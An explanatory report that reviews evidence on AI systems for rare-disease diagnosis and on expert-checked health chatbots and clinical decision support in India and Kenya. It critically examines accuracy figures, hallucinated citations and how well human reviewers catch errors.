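*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Doctors know of more than 7,000 such diseases, about 80% of them genetic, and researchers discover another 260 to 280 genetic ones each year. Most clinicians may see only a few patients with rare diseases in a career, according to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*.

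Existing records are scattered. One patient's symptoms, test results and family history can be in several databases that use different identifiers and vocabularies. Privacy rules also make the records hard to pool. When Zhao and colleagues tested AI models on patients from two Chinese hospitals, they used only models that ran on local machines, which ruled out the leading commercial ones.

Many records are also too vague to use. Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai had records of 42,248 patients, about 14,100 of whom had a rare disease. Software could not extract usable symptoms for 8,278 of the rare-disease patients, more than half.

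### Orphanet, OMIM and a dictionary of symptoms

Three databases that people curate make up for some of this:

- Orphanet, which the French medical research institute INSERM coordinates, describes over 6,000 rare diseases, including their causes, frequency, diagnosis and treatment. Its staff write the summaries and outside experts review them.
- Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), based at Johns Hopkins University, covers more than 17,000 genes and the disorders associated with them. Its writers read new papers and summarise the evidence that links a gene to a disorder.
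- The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which an international group of researchers maintains, gives a code to each of more than 18,000 signs and symptoms. Curators read published cases and record which signs occur in which disease, and they have made over 156,000 such links.

A database entry can't be more reliable than the papers it is based on. If a disease has only a few published cases, one mistaken report can distort its entry.

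To use these databases, someone has to translate a patient's notes into codes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a cough, breathlessness, repeated chest infections and inflamed blood vessels. Her notes become five codes, including HP:0002205 for recurrent respiratory infections and HP:0002633 for vasculitis. The codes don't include the fluid that an X-ray showed around her right lung.

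In their own system, a language model rewrites each symptom in standard terms, and a second program then finds the closest HPO term or drops the symptom if no term is close enough. Five physicians, who did not know which codes came from the system, compared its results for 366 patients with codes that experts had chosen by hand. They judged 13% of the system's results incorrect and 19% better than the experts' codes. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, got 58% wrong when it did the job alone. In one case the system hallucinated sepsis in a patient whose notes mentioned only an autoinflammatory syndrome, and every later search would start from that error. Doctors who use the web version can correct the codes before the search begins.

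### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

The system is called DeepRare, and it works as follows:

1. It converts the patient's notes into HPO codes.
2. It searches the web, PubMed (a database of over 34 million biomedical papers), Orphanet, OMIM and general references such as Wikipedia. A small language model summarises each page and discards any that aren't medical.
3. It looks for patients with similar codes in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases.
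4. It runs older diagnostic programs. If the patient has had genetic sequencing, one of these, Exomiser, ranks the variants (differences in the patient's DNA) by how likely they are to cause the disease.
5. The main language model proposes five diagnoses. The system matches each to a name in Orphanet or OMIM, drops those with no match, and searches for more evidence on the rest.
6. The model judges whether each diagnosis fits the patient. If it rejects them all, the system searches again more widely. Otherwise it gives the doctor a ranked list with reasons and numbered references.

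Zhao and colleagues tested how often the system's first-listed diagnosis was correct when it had only the patient's symptoms. GPT-4o decided whether each suggestion matched the recorded diagnosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, was the next best method on average.

| Source of cases | Cases | DeepRare | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers (MME) | 40 | 70% | 28% |
| Published papers (LIRICAL) | 370 | 56% | 38% |
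| Developmental disorders database (DDD) | 2,283 | 43% | 34% |
| Uploaded by scientists (RAMEDIS) | 624 | 73% | 42% |
| Shared by patients (MyGene2) | 146 | 73% | 34% |
| Clinic in Hannover | 88 | 57% | 44% |
| Hospital in Boston (MIMIC) | 1,875 | 29% | 14% |

*Share of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct, from Zhao and colleagues.*

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), the version published in Nature, repeats the headline averages of 57% for DeepRare and 33% for Claude. These averages weight each set of cases equally, so 40 published cases count as much as 1,875 hospital patients. Weighting each case equally gives about 44% and 28%. DeepRare is still well ahead, but the models it beat date from early 2025 or before, and a current model might close part of the gap.

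Some of DeepRare's lead comes from the case bank. On the 40 MME cases, GPT-4o got 2.5% right alone and 62.5% with the bank. Zhao and colleagues had removed identical cases from the bank, but very similar ones remained. A better test of scarcity used 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases did not appear in the bank. DeepRare got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of all the Xinhua patients tested. DeepSeek-V3 alone got 26% of them right, compared with 42% of all the Xinhua patients, so these diseases were harder even without a case bank.

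DeepRare also did better than five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. Its first diagnosis was correct for 64% of 163 patients, compared with an average of 55% for the physicians. The physicians could use search engines, but they worked from the same list of codes as the system, and Xinhua patients had only four codes on average. Doctors in a clinic can examine patients and ask them questions, so this comparison doesn't show that DeepRare would do better than doctors there. Adding genetic data raised DeepRare's score on 168 Xinhua patients from 40% to 69%, compared with 56% for Exomiser alone.

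Other evidence on rarity is mixed. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* found that four models did well on a common lung disease and substantially worse on a rare disease, but it tested only one disease of each kind, so the rare one may have been harder to diagnose for reasons other than rarity. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* compared models' descriptions of diseases with Orphanet's and found that how closely they matched hardly depended on how common the disease was. Both results could be true, because describing a named disease is easier than diagnosing it from a patient's symptoms.

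### What the specialists checked

Ten specialists in rare diseases reviewed DeepRare's references for 180 randomly chosen cases, with three specialists on each case. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's diagnosis. On average, they judged 95.4% of the references accurate. The errors were either web addresses that the model had made up or sources that were unrelated to the patient's true disease because the diagnosis was wrong.

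The 95% score is good evidence that most of the references were real and on topic, but much weaker evidence about the diagnoses. In roughly four in ten of the test cases, none of DeepRare's five suggestions was right. The score could hardly have been so high if the specialists had marked down every reference to a wrong disease, so they must have accepted many sound references for wrong diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues say the result confirms that the reasoning is valid, but the specialists were scoring references, and a poor argument can cite an accurate reference.

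In a separate review, three specialists classified 200 cases in which all five of DeepRare's suggestions were wrong. In 82 cases the system had given too much weight to some symptoms and too little to others, in 77 it had chosen a disease that looks much like the right one, and in 31 it had chosen a related disease. Only five cases involved a factual error and five a misuse of evidence. Someone who checked only the facts and references would therefore have missed about 95% of these failures.

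DeepRare also automatically checks that each link's address is properly formed and that the website responds before the doctor sees it. It doesn't check the page's content, so a link to a real article about another disease passes.

### Real papers about the wrong disease

Such links are common when a model cites from memory. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave five general models 36 scenarios about neuromuscular diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. When not asked for citations, the models gave no relevant PubMed IDs. The researchers then told three of the models to cite a PubMed ID for every claim.

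Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 577 different numbers. Of these, 34 did not exist and 455 belonged to real papers in unrelated fields. The other 88 (15%) led to papers on neuromuscular disease, though those papers did not necessarily support the claims. A link check like DeepRare's would have caught at most the 34 that did not exist. Ahmed and colleagues consider citations to unrelated papers worse than no citations, because a doctor who looks one up finds a real paper and may not check further.

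The researchers' remedy is a database, built from PubMed abstracts and curated sources such as Orphanet and OMIM, that stores each fact with the number of the paper it came from. A model that answered from this database cited 203 papers, all in the right field. The same model produced no verifiable citations when it had similar material as plain text, which is unsurprising because the researchers had left the paper numbers out of that text.

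Ahmed and colleagues also report 99% "claim-support agreement" on a sample of 200 claims, meaning that the cited abstract did not contradict 99% of them. Only 53% followed from the abstract. The rest were on the same topic but were not stated there, though the full papers may have supported some of them. GPT-4.1 graded the claims and had also written the answers. Three neurologists rated the system's answers as clearly easier to verify than the alternatives, but the AI judges' ratings did not show this difference.

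### From suggestion to confirmed diagnosis

None of this shows how such a system performs with patients. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) said that DeepRare's clinical impact "remains to be proven". Zhao and colleagues report that hospitals have tried it and become more efficient, but they don't report how many errors were caught.

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI reanalysed 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. People first reduced each patient's genetic data from perhaps 500,000 variants to several thousand and prepared a list of symptom codes. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research then proposed explanations, with evidence for each. At least two team members reviewed every explanation, and a certified laboratory had to confirm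 a finding before the family heard of it.

The work led to 18 diagnoses, including Kyra's. Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of them, but the researchers' records didn't show this.

Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's rare-disease centre, says in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) that the model usually named two to six candidates per case, and that perhaps none would be right. That implies between 750 and 2,250 candidates for 18 diagnoses. The team did not measure how much time false leads took. Reviewers checked all of the model's candidates, but the share of errors they caught is unknown, and they could see how confident the model was, which may have influenced them. Laboratory confirmation protects families from some of the wrong candidates that reviewers accept, but no similar step recovers the correct ones they reject.

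Invented links between genes and diseases are especially hard to spot here, because a false link can look like a discovery. In one case the model connected a patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment, to the gene S1PR1. Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, at first thought this was wrong, but then found that the model had drawn the idea from several papers, one of them published around 2000. Until laboratory work is done, nobody can say whether the link is real.

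The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario already uses a simpler tool on its patients. ThinkRare searches health records for children who may have a rare disease, using criteria that experts chose, and leaves the diagnosis to specialists. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports 21 new diagnoses and a success rate of 70%. That rate can't include children the tool should have flagged but didn't.

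### When the same experts write the answers

Rare diseases have so few specialists that the people able to audit a system have often helped write its reference data. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) found that language models were less accurate than traditional diagnostic tools (*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*). Several of these researchers also built HPO or Exomiser. Zhao and colleagues, who were presenting a language-model system, found that language models generally beat the two traditional symptom-based tools they tested. Neither team was neutral, but both may be right because the studies used different tools and cases.

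The test cases can have the same problem. DeepRare's largest set, DDD, comes from a database in which curators link genes to diseases, and its 2,283 cases cover 2,150 diseases. Because so few diseases appear more than once, many of the cases are probably closer to a curator's summary of a disease than to one patient's messy record. A system that searches OMIM and Orphanet may then be matching one expert summary to another based on the same few papers.

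A group of experts can also make the same mistake. Before the Boston team worked on its unsolved cases, it tested the model on 20 solved ones, and the model seemed to get 19 right. When the researchers rechecked the twentieth, they found that the patient had two conditions and they had missed one. They discovered this only because the model's answer differed from theirs, and they would have marked it correct if it had named the same single condition.

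A laboratory test is more independent than another expert's opinion, but not completely independent. It can confirm that a patient carries a variant, but specialists still rely largely on published cases and on databases that their colleagues maintain to decide whether the variant causes the disease.

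## CataractBot and ASHABot: health chatbots backed by human experts in India

Specialists checked DeepRare's references for a study, but two chatbots in India have made expert checking part of a daily service. CataractBot answers questions from patients awaiting cataract surgery, and ASHABot answers questions from village health workers. Both run on WhatsApp and use Build Your Own expert Bot, open-source software that Microsoft's *BYOeB* describes as a platform for chatbots whose answers experts can verify and edit.

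At the hospital, experts are supposed to check every answer CataractBot gives. ASHABot, which is used in villages, sends experts only the questions it couldn't answer. CataractBot's arrangement mostly worked and ASHABot's mostly didn't, more because of the experts' jobs than because of the software.

### A patient's question

There is plenty of text about cataract surgery, but a general model lacks information about a particular hospital's practices. Doctors at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore told researchers that they often prefer a cheaper manual technique to the one most common worldwide. Their patients also ask questions that foreign guidelines don't cover, such as when they can resume ayurvedic nasal therapy.

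*CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes how hospital staff built a knowledge base from consent forms, guidelines and lists of common questions. A doctor and a patient coordinator (who handles scheduling and other arrangements) recorded 153 real questions over a week and graded the system's answers. Staff then improved the documents, and the team repeated the process three times.

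Suppose a patient's daughter asks in Kannada whether her father can drink tea before the operation. Her question goes through these steps:

1. Software translates it into English, and GPT-4 classifies it as medical, logistical or small talk.
2. The system retrieves the three most relevant passages from the knowledge base. GPT-4 writes an answer from them, or replies "I don't know" if they don't contain one. The daughter gets the reply in about ten seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has verified it.
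3. Her father's surgeon receives the question, the reply and some details about the patient, and has to say whether the answer is "accurate and complete".
4. If the surgeon taps "Yes", a green tick replaces the question mark. If the surgeon taps "No", a red cross appears and the chatbot tells the daughter to wait. The surgeon types a rough correction, GPT-4 merges it with the original answer, and she receives the new version with a green tick.
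5. If the surgeon hasn't responded after three hours, a second doctor gets the question too. Both receive reminders after six hours.
6. A senior surgeon later reviews the corrected answers, edits them where necessary and decides which to add to the knowledge base.

Coordinators check the answers to logistical questions in the same way.

The system saves time by not showing the surgeon the merged answer in step 4, so the green tick can appear on text that no expert has read. Researchers later examined 60 randomly chosen merged answers and found that GPT-4 had incorporated the correction properly in all of them. Frequent failures are therefore unlikely, though a sample of 60 can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent.

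A bigger weakness is that the expert checks the answer only after the daughter has read it. The team considered holding answers back until an expert had approved them, but hospital staff expected that patients would then phone repeatedly or search online. Sending answers immediately seems sensible for questions about tea, but a patient can act on a wrong answer before the red cross arrives. In the first trial, with 49 patients and companions, one companion pointed out that eye drops were due every two hours, so an answer about them was useless if it took longer.

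### Twenty-four weeks at the hospital

In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) describe the hospital's 24-week run of the service. It signed up 550 people, 318 of whom sent a total of 1,992 messages. Of these, 1,797 were questions for five doctors and two coordinators, and the rest were small talk.

The experts approved 1,347 of the answers unchanged and corrected another 301. Together these make up 91.71% of the total, which is high coverage for busy staff who were not paid for the work in the first trial. Verification took 160 minutes on average, but the time varied widely.

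The experts left 1.26% of medical answers unverified, compared with 25.14% of logistical answers. Many logistical questions were about one patient's arrangements, such as the time of an operation. The hospital was supposed to phone each family the day before surgery, and 38% of all logistical questions arrived on that day, many of them repeats. One companion asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine suggested questions in search of an answer.

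The chatbot couldn't answer questions about a patient's surgery time because its designers had decided, for privacy reasons, not to connect it to the hospital's scheduling system or medical records, so a coordinator had to answer them. When an expert corrects general advice, the new answer can go into the knowledge base, which can save the expert from correcting it again. One patient's surgery time can't be reused in this way, so answering these questions wouldn't reduce the coordinators' work the next day. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that this lack of incentive, along with the rush before surgery, explains why experts often ignored such questions.

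Even when experts responded, the exchange could fail. Some experts asked for the patient's identification number, but the chatbot couldn't handle a conversation with several turns, so when the patient sent the number, it replied "I don't know" again.

### A rising approval rate

The experts approved 65.60% of answers in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing knowledge base, which probably explains at least part of it.

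About 45% of the replies that experts rejected were "I don't know", which is incomplete rather than false. The share of such replies fell by about 8 percentage points over the study, which could explain up to two-fifths of the 19-point rise in approval. This fall is good evidence that the knowledge base improved, because the number of "I don't know" replies doesn't depend on how strict the experts are.

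The rest of the rise is harder to interpret. The answers may have become more accurate, but the experts may also have got used to tapping "Yes". A doctor in the first trial thought the answers had improved with time and added, "I am mostly just saying yes." A careful reviewer of a good system might say this, but so might one who had stopped reading closely. The hospital could have checked whether the answers had improved by asking a doctor from outside the project to grade a mixture of early and late answers with the dates removed.

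Doctors also passed some of their work to coordinators, who had less medical training. Experts could forward a question that had gone to the wrong kind of expert, but when the researchers checked 60 forwarded questions, the software had classified all of them correctly. Doctors had forwarded easy medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery, to the coordinators. This may be a sensible use of doctors' time, but it means a medical answer can have a green tick without a doctor's approval.

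### Did the experts catch the hallucinations?

The researchers reviewed the messages by hand and found hallucinations in the replies to five of them, or 0.25%. In one case a patient typed only "Reports?" and CataractBot replied that the test reports had already gone to the surgical team, which would take any necessary precautions. The bot had no access to any patient's reports.

Sachdeva and colleagues don't say what the experts did with these five answers. The experts may have corrected all of them, approved some or left some unverified, so we can't tell from the study how often experts caught errors. The hospital also didn't plant known errors in the queue to measure this. The "Reports?" answer is somewhat worrying because it concerned one patient's records, and experts often skipped such questions.

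Experts can miss errors. In the first trial, the senior surgeon approved a knowledge base entry in which the hospital's phone number had an extra digit. Ramjee and colleagues report that the chatbot gave the wrong number to three people before the team fixed it. Checking these replies against the knowledge base would not have caught the error, because the entry itself was wrong. This mistake was minor, but an extra digit in a drug dose could get through in the same way.

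Patients had little reason to suspect such errors. Several said they trusted the service because experts checked the answers, and one said he trusted it only when he saw the green tick. After seeing an expert correct an answer, some had less trust in later replies that had not yet been verified. This was reasonable, since experts had marked 29% of the first trial's answers as incorrect.

### Ten days or two weeks

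The growing knowledge base also picked up contradictions. One of them developed as follows:

1. CataractBot advised that a patient could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and a doctor approved the answer.
2. Another doctor received the same advice and corrected it to "Ideally wait for 2 weeks."
3. The senior surgeon added this correction to the knowledge base, where the ten-day advice remained.
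4. The chatbot then told some patients ten days, some two weeks and others 10 to 14 days. Doctors kept correcting these answers to suit their own preferences.

Doctors can reasonably differ by a few days, so no single expert made an obvious mistake. The problem arose because the process dealt with one answer at a time, and the senior surgeon could not easily see what the knowledge base already contained on the same subject. Digital Green's check for conflicts between farming facts was designed to find this kind of problem.

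The senior surgeon also sometimes preferred different advice from the operating doctor. When someone asked about using a sewing machine after surgery, the operating doctor advised waiting a month, and the senior surgeon changed this to about three weeks before adding the answer. The operating doctor's next patient might therefore receive advice the doctor had never agreed with.

Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base, with standard answers in which doctors fill in their own numbers. Patients would then get the same advice from the chatbot as from their surgeon. This wouldn't settle which doctor's number has better evidence behind it, a question that predates the chatbot.

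These disagreements also affect the approval rate. One doctor judged the ten-day answer accurate and another judged it inaccurate, so some of the "errors" in the study were differences of opinion. A system could score better by matching each answer to the right doctor.

### A health worker's question

ASHABot works where there are fewer experts to ask. India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, local women who visit families to help with pregnancy, infant care, vaccination and contraception. They start with three to four weeks of training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months and each cover several villages. ASHAs often hesitate to ask these supervisors basic questions because some have been scolded for not knowing the answers.

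Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) built ASHABot with Khushi Baby, a non-profit in Rajasthan. Its knowledge base started with the government's training manual for ASHAs. Khushi Baby then collected 197 common questions, found that the chatbot couldn't answer 76 of them, and added documents to fill the gaps.

Suppose an ASHA asks in Hindi how to care for a two-kilogram baby at home. If the knowledge base covers this, GPT-4 answers her at once, with no expert involved. If it doesn't, the chatbot replies "I don't know" and asks several nurse-midwives whether they will take a question. Those who accept can answer by text or voice. Once the software has at least three relevant replies, it sends the ASHA the most common answer. If there is a tie, it asks more midwives. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add the answer to the knowledge base.

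Unlike CataractBot, ASHABot didn't send every answer for checking, because the midwives were already overworked, and it asked for several opinions because midwives have much less training than surgeons. But the midwives received only the questions that the official documents hadn't answered, which tended to be the hard or badly worded ones.

The team first tried the system with its own staff and Khushi Baby's field workers. Between March and May 2024, the testers asked 374 questions and reviewed the replies:

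- 273 were accurate and complete.
- 17 were accurate but incomplete.
- 9 were inaccurate.
- 75 were "I don't know", mostly because of translation and transcription errors. For example, the software translated "ASHA" as "hope", which is what the Hindi word means.

About 3% of the actual answers were therefore inaccurate. The researchers traced three of the nine errors to discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer against only one of those documents could easily have approved a wrong dose or rejected a correct one. The team added doctor-verified answers and instructed the model to prioritize recent updates.

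The 3% figure may be too low, because many of the reviewers were field workers. In a separate evaluation, one doctor graded 63 answers and gave an average accuracy score of 94%, while another graded 100 answers and gave an average of 85%. This difference is another sign that a single reviewer's score isn't a firm measure of accuracy.

### Nineteen answers in 107 days

The main deployment ran for 107 days from May 2024, with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives. The ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions. The chatbot answered 1,348 of them (83.6%) from its knowledge base and forwarded the other 264.

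The system sent the midwives 6,915 prompts to get answers to those 264 questions. They accepted 1,491 of the prompts, but often didn't answer after accepting. They reached a consensus on only 19 questions, or one for every 364 prompts. A consensus answer took 58.6 hours on average, by which time the ASHA had usually found the information elsewhere.

| | CataractBot | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|
| People asking | Patients and companions | Village health workers |
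| Experts | 5 doctors, 2 coordinators | 15 nurse-midwives |
| What experts receive | All medical and logistical answers | Only unanswered questions |
| Items sent to experts | 1,797 | 264 |
| Items that experts resolved | 1,648 (92%) | 19 (7%) |
| Average wait for the result | 2.7 hours | 58.6 hours |

*Expert involvement in the two main deployments, calculated from Sachdeva and colleagues and Ramjee and colleagues.*

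No expert checked any of the 1,348 automatic answers before an ASHA received them. The researchers and Khushi Baby's staff monitored the conversations throughout, but they haven't published a count of the errors they found. ASHAs who responded to an occasional poll called the answer helpful 95.7% of the time, but as with the farmers' satisfaction scores, this doesn't show that the answers were right.

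Calling ASHABot a chatbot with experts "in the loop" describes its design accurately but is misleading about its use, because experts supplied about 1% of the answers to clinical questions. Doctors' earlier work on the knowledge base probably did far more to prevent errors.

### Why the nurse-midwives stayed silent

The midwives had a harder task than the doctors. Experts at the hospital could handle three-quarters of the answers by tapping "Yes", and one doctor estimated that a question took 15 to 20 seconds. The midwives had to write every answer themselves. They also got more requests, because each question went to several people. Each midwife received 461 prompts, more than four a day, while each hospital expert had about one and a half answers to check per day, not counting reminders and questions passed on from colleagues.

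The midwives also had less reason than the doctors to make the effort. The doctors were looking after their own patients, and each general correction could reduce their future work. Most midwives regarded answering as another online task and saw nothing to gain from it. The chatbot sent them the same thank-you message whatever they wrote, even if the answer was wrong or "I do not know", and never showed them the correct answer. Some midwives resented questions they considered too basic for experienced ASHAs to ask.

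Both groups worried about leaving a written record. A doctor at the hospital said that experts had to be "very lawyer-like" in their replies. The midwives' greater fear was that others would discover they didn't know something, so most ignored questions they couldn't answer. Because a midwife who was too busy to reply looked the same as one who didn't know the answer, it was harder to tell whether the service needed more midwives or better-trained ones.

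Leaving a question unanswered was sometimes the responsible choice. One midwife didn't answer a question about how much walking is safe in pregnancy because the advice depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk, and the system gave her no way to ask. Clinicians who see AI advice during a visit can ask the patient. Another question went unanswered because speech recognition turned "BCG", the tuberculosis vaccine, into "BCC", which a midwife assumed was a vaccine she had never heard of.

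Some useful answers never reached the ASHAs. One midwife learned the symptoms of ectopic pregnancy from a video, but found them too long to summarise and didn't reply. Questions received 2.28 responses on average, so many probably fell just short of the three that the software needed. Accepting a single reply would have produced more answers, but it would also have raised the risk of one person's mistake going straight to an ASHA.

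A simpler option would have been to pay one doctor to answer the forwarded questions, since there were only about two and a half a day. It's hard to see why a service for 20 ASHAs needed 15 people to do this. The researchers suggest limiting the demands on midwives and finding ways to motivate them, which would help if the service must rely on existing supervisors.

### When the health worker is the last check

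Since no expert checked most of ASHABot's answers, the ASHAs had to notice errors themselves. Khushi Baby warned them during training that the chatbot could be wrong and told them to consult their midwife when in doubt. The ASHAs first tested it on questions they could already answer. As it kept getting these right, they checked it less.

Many ASHAs came to trust ASHABot more than their supervisors. ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot if it disagreed with a midwife, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. They also knew midwives made mistakes. One ASHA had reported a midwife for giving a pregnant woman a deworming drug at three months instead of six.

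In a crowded session, an ASHA accidentally swapped the vaccines meant for two babies, one aged two and a half months and the other three and a half. She asked the chatbot, which replied in an unchecked answer that she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have kept visiting the children to make sure they were well. Nothing indicates that the advice was wrong or that either baby was harmed. But a nurse would probably have wanted to know about the swap, and after the chatbot's reply the ASHA no longer had a reason to report it.

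Human checking could also reinforce a mistaken belief. The most active ASHA believed that iron tablets should be taken at night after food, while the chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her midwife, who agreed with her, and she kept her belief. Ramjee and colleagues say that the chatbot was right. A catch rate alone would miss false alarms like this, because it measures only how many of the chatbot's errors people catch.

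A separate experiment provides the best measurement of how well ASHAs spot errors. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed mock-ups of chatbot conversations to 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan and asked whether they would follow the advice. Half the answers were deliberately wrong. None of the participants had used this kind of chatbot before.

On routine questions with clear answers, such as when to give a vaccine, the ASHAs would have followed 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the wrong advice. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth, they would have followed 61.7% of the wrong advice. They would have rejected only about four in ten errors, even on subjects their training covered. In real use they might do better, because they could look up an answer or call a colleague, but they would also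 be busier.

Whether participants accepted wrong advice depended heavily on how the chatbot presented itself. When the advice came as a story about a fellow ASHA, they accepted it 90% of the time on clear questions and every time on hard ones. When it came in the formal voice of the health department, they accepted it 9% of the time on clear questions and 7% on hard ones. Each percentage is based on 11 to 20 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too big to dismiss. Participants said the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training.

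They nevertheless liked the friendly version best and the official one least. ASHABot mixed the two approaches. Its WhatsApp name, ASHA Saheli, means a female friend of ASHAs, and its welcome messages mentioned the government. The experiment suggests that a service could catch more errors by sounding less pleasant, though ASHAs might then stop using it.

### What happened to ASHABot

ASHABot should also be compared with the advice ASHAs give without it. For *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) had an actor make scripted phone calls to 20 ASHAs, asking about family planning. The ASHAs' estimates of how long a woman needs to recover from sterilisation ranged from eight days to two months, and none of them said that the figure was uncertain. Some denied that a contraceptive injection could disturb menstruation, a well-known side effect that ASHABot had explained correctly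 to an ASHA in the earlier trial. ASHABot's unchecked answers may well have been better than what many women would otherwise have heard.

Expanding the service would require many more reviewers if every answer were still to be checked. The 20 ASHAs in the trial received about 0.6 automatic answers each per day. If a million ASHAs used it as much, and a reviewer needed 20 seconds per answer, checking everything would take about 3,500 hours a day, or roughly 500 full-time reviewers. This estimate is optimistic because corrections take longer than approvals, but it suggests that money would be a bigger obstacle than feasibility. Microsoft says that the team is instead exploring AI agents that work in parallel to assure quality. These would respond much faster than midwives. They might also find mistranslations and answers that don't match the documents, but they would have little basis for judging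 answers when the documents don't cover the question or contradict each other.

Low use may be the more immediate problem. Of the 20 ASHAs whom Sehgal and colleagues interviewed, 19 had heard of ASHA Saheli, but none had used it in the past month, and several seemed to confuse it with other apps. One said she had too much other work, much of it digital reporting. Another said she and her colleagues couldn't afford to use WhatsApp for this.

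## AI Consult: clinicians weigh AI advice in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult runs inside the medical records software at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, so it is harder to avoid than a chatbot that a busy health worker can leave unopened. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box on her screen showed advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

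Njeri is a clinical officer. Clinical officers train for three years and then do a year's internship. They provide most of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. Her team may see five or six patients an hour. The AI checks her notes for mistakes, and she has to judge whether its advice is right.

### A traffic light in the medical record

Penda's first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it in January 2025:

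1. The officer fills in part of the record, such as the symptoms, test orders, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to the next box.
2. The software sends everything she has entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
3. Penda's instructions go with it. They summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines, describe the clinics and give examples of problems that deserve each colour of alert.
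4. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green is a tick, and yellow is a bell that she can click or ignore. Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to change anything.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Red alerts also appeared too often at first, because the model judged notes against a fuller medical history than these clinics normally record. Penda relaxed that standard so that officers wouldn't start ignoring the pop-ups.

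The local instructions matter because models like GPT-4o learn mostly from text about richer countries' health systems. The button version had no Kenyan guidelines to consult, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe some of the resulting errors in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). The model read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are expected.

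A green tick is weak reassurance even with the guidelines. Physicians who reviewed visits for Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours therefore helped predict treatment errors, but the error rate for tests was about 30% whatever the colour.

### Almost 40,000 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its officers at 15 clinics. For the others, the tool logged alerts that nobody saw. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a month of familiarisation, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors than the others in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

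Those percentages come from a strict standard. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error per 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that officers made a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that such high starting error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

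Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with chance-corrected scores of 0.22 to 0.29 out of 1. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. Note length is a bigger worry. By the end of the study, the typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A physician who sees only the notes can't tell whether an officer asked more questions or wrote more down. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have adapted their notes to what a language model checks for.

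OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned against "premature celebration" of results like these in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they left with the antibiotic they wanted.

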